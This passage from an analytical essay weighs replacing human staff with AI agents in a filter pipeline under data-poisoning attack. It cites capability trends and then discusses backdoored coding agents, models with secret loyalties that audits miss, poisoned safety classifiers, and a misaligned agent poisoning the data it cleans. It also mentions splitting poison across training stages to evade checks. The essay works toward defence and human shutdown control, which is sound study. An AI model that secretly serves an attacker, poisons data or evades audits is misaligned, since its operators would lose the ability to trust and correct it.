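The best case for doing without staff comes from AI agents that can work on their own for many hours. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task a model completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. If the trend continues for a year, models will reach tasks about ten times as long.

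Such agents are well suited to much of an investigation. Once someone has noticed that the model lets one account's threats through, an agent can trace the error to suspicious records, delete them, retrain a copy of the model and check whether the error is gone. If it isn't, the agent can try another group of records. Each attempt has a clear result, so an agent that fails half the time can keep trying. It can also read every record and log entry, which no human investigator would have time to do.

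Results on everyday research work are more uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. The first result is encouraging because checking on a training run is close to what a pipeline engineer does every month, but an agent that fails about one check in five would need some backup.

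When nobody has noticed a failure, the investigator has to invent a test that might reveal one. METR tested a similar skill by asking models to design new evaluations for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. An evaluation for general use probably has to meet a higher standard than a test for one camera system. Still, I expect today's agents to be much better at tracing a known failure than at thinking of one nobody has seen, although the second skill is also improving.

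### When the investigator is the problem

An agent that replaces an engineer is a trained model, and an attacker may have poisoned it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. If an operator gave a poisoned agent control of its pipeline, the attacker could change the filter, the test cases and the logs together. A disloyal engineer could do the same, but the attacker would have to recruit them, and the same agent may work for hundreds of operators.

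In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study the most worrying version of this, a model with a secret loyalty. A model has a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions serve the interests of a particular person, company or state and nobody has told the people who run, audit or use it. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, mentions a real case that resembles one. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to look up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which its maker, xAI, said it had not intended.

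The tools that watch for such behavior can be poisoned too. Kwon and colleagues cite work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests. The classifier otherwise performed so close to normal that testers trying to break it might not have noticed. Attackers might also split their poison between a model's early training and its later fine-tuning, so that each part looks harmless on its own. An agent that inspects only this month's records would miss the other part.

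Questioning the agent before using it doesn't offer much protection. Lamerton and Roger tested audits on models they had trained to favor one politician. With a realistic amount of information, auditors who saw only the models' answers couldn't tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never worked, even when the auditor knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

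An agent in charge of cleaning the data would also be well placed to poison it, even without an outside attacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* includes a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, among the possible attackers.

A common reply is to have agents from different companies check each other. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties at different AI companies are uncorrelated, so one company's model can help expose another's. This seems right for a loyalty that an insider planted at one company. The argument is weaker if the attacker put poison on public web pages, since several companies may have collected them. It also doesn't cover ordinary blind spots, which language models from different companies often share, so two agents might catch each other's planted loyalties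 but both miss the same clean-label poison.

Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated. They also want AI developers to adopt "zero-trust" rules for access to training, so that nobody, including executives, gets access because of rank alone. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model.

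A state could follow most of this advice, though one under sanctions might have few vendors to choose from. The access rule is harder to follow in a pipeline with no staff. If the person who proposes a change to the filter can't also approve it, the operator needs a second person or a second agent it has reason to trust. A ruler who insists on personal control over the system would also have to accept that someone else could block a change.

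### Stopping the system

A simple rule can freeze updates when false alarms pass a limit, and it will act faster than a person. But as with automatic rollback, someone has to decide when it is safe to restart them.

OpenAI has automated much of its own research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Keeping that decision with people is one company's choice and doesn't show that software couldn't make it.

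An operator could let an agent decide whether to shut down a poisoned model. The agent would weigh the risk of leaving the model running against the consequences of leaving the police without one, using values a person had given it in advance. But the agent itself may be compromised, and a shutdown that depended on it would then be useless. A person therefore still needs to control the shutdown, through a switch the agent can't reach. One trusted official with a phone could do this, and even a very repressive state can find one.

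### Three pipelines compared

The worked case gives a rough idea of what a small staff is worth. A month brings in 100,000 records, 100 of them poisoned, and 50 poisoned records in the training data might be enough for the attack. The operator has three options:

- **People sampling.** Reviewers read 1,000 random records at 13 seconds each, which takes under four hours.
- **Software alone.** A program ranks the records and deletes the most suspicious ones.
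- **Software with a small staff.** The same program ranks the records, but people examine 300 of the suspicious ones. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours, about a third of one person's month.

If the staff confirm at least two poisoned records, the operator can use SAGE to look for the rest. The comparison uses these figures:

| Figure | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| False labels that people catch | 92% | Measured, with three annotators and small images |
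| Clean-label poison that people catch at a glance | 14% or less | Measured, with 15 annotators and small images |
| False labels among the 300 records that software ranks highest | 80 of 100 | Assumed, based on a much smaller test |
| Clean-label poison that a text filter catches when it flags 2% of records | 39% | Measured with 2% poison, assumed to hold at 0.1% |
| Clean-label poison that people recognize in ten minutes | 50% | Assumed |
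| Poison that SAGE finds after two confirmations | 96% | Measured on images with 1% poison, assumed for text with 0.1% |

They give the following results, where "left" means poisoned records still in the training data:

| Attack | People sampling | Software alone | Software with a small staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false labels | 60% chance of catching any | 20 left | 27 left |
| 100 clean-label records in one month | 13% chance or less of catching any | 61 left | 79% chance of confirming two, after which about 4 are left |
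| 10 clean-label records a month for ten months | 13% chance or less of catching any | 61 left after ten months | 68% chance of confirming two before 50 get through |

Staff make little difference against false labels. They let through 7 more poisoned records than simple deletion would, because they sometimes approve a false label. They also save about 200 of the 220 clean records that the software would have deleted, but 200 records out of 100,000 are too few to justify a salary. The software might not need to find the false labels at all, since Levine and Feizi's voting method could tolerate hundreds of them on many images when the content was clean.

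Staff could help most with clean-label poison. The filter flags 2,000 records, of which 39 are poisoned, so the 300 that people examine contain about 6. A random 300 from the whole dataset would usually contain none. If people recognize half of the 6, they will probably have the two confirmations that SAGE needs.

That depends on the assumed 50%. If people did no better in ten minutes than the annotators did at a glance, the chance of two confirmations would fall to 20%. They would also wrongly mark about 27 clean records as poisoned, and SAGE would then discard other clean records that resemble them. A small staff has to be good at this work, and an operator that hired the cheapest reviewers available might be better off with software alone.

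In the slow attack, the poison makes up 1% of a month's 1,000 "threatening" posts, too little to shift a filter's baseline by much, but it becomes dangerous as it accumulates in the stored data. The filter lets about 6 poisoned records through each month, so the fiftieth arrives in the ninth month. There is a 68% chance that staff will have confirmed two by the end of the eighth month, and they can then search all the earlier months. That search only works if the operator has kept the old records and the attacker has kept using the same method. Software alone would delete the same 39% every month without linking the cases.

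A better filter would reduce the need for staff. At Telltale's published rates, software alone would leave only 4 poisoned records, and staff could do little more than restore some of the clean records it deleted. If an adaptive attacker kept all the poison below the filter's threshold, staff would find none in the records it flagged. They could examine 300 random records instead, but there would be only a 26% chance that at least one was poisoned.

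The examiner in this calculation could also be an AI agent. If it recognized half of the poisoned records it examined, the results would be the same, and it could examine all 2,000 flagged records instead of 300. But the operator would then have to trust the agent's verdicts, and checking a sample of them would again require someone who can tell when they are wrong.
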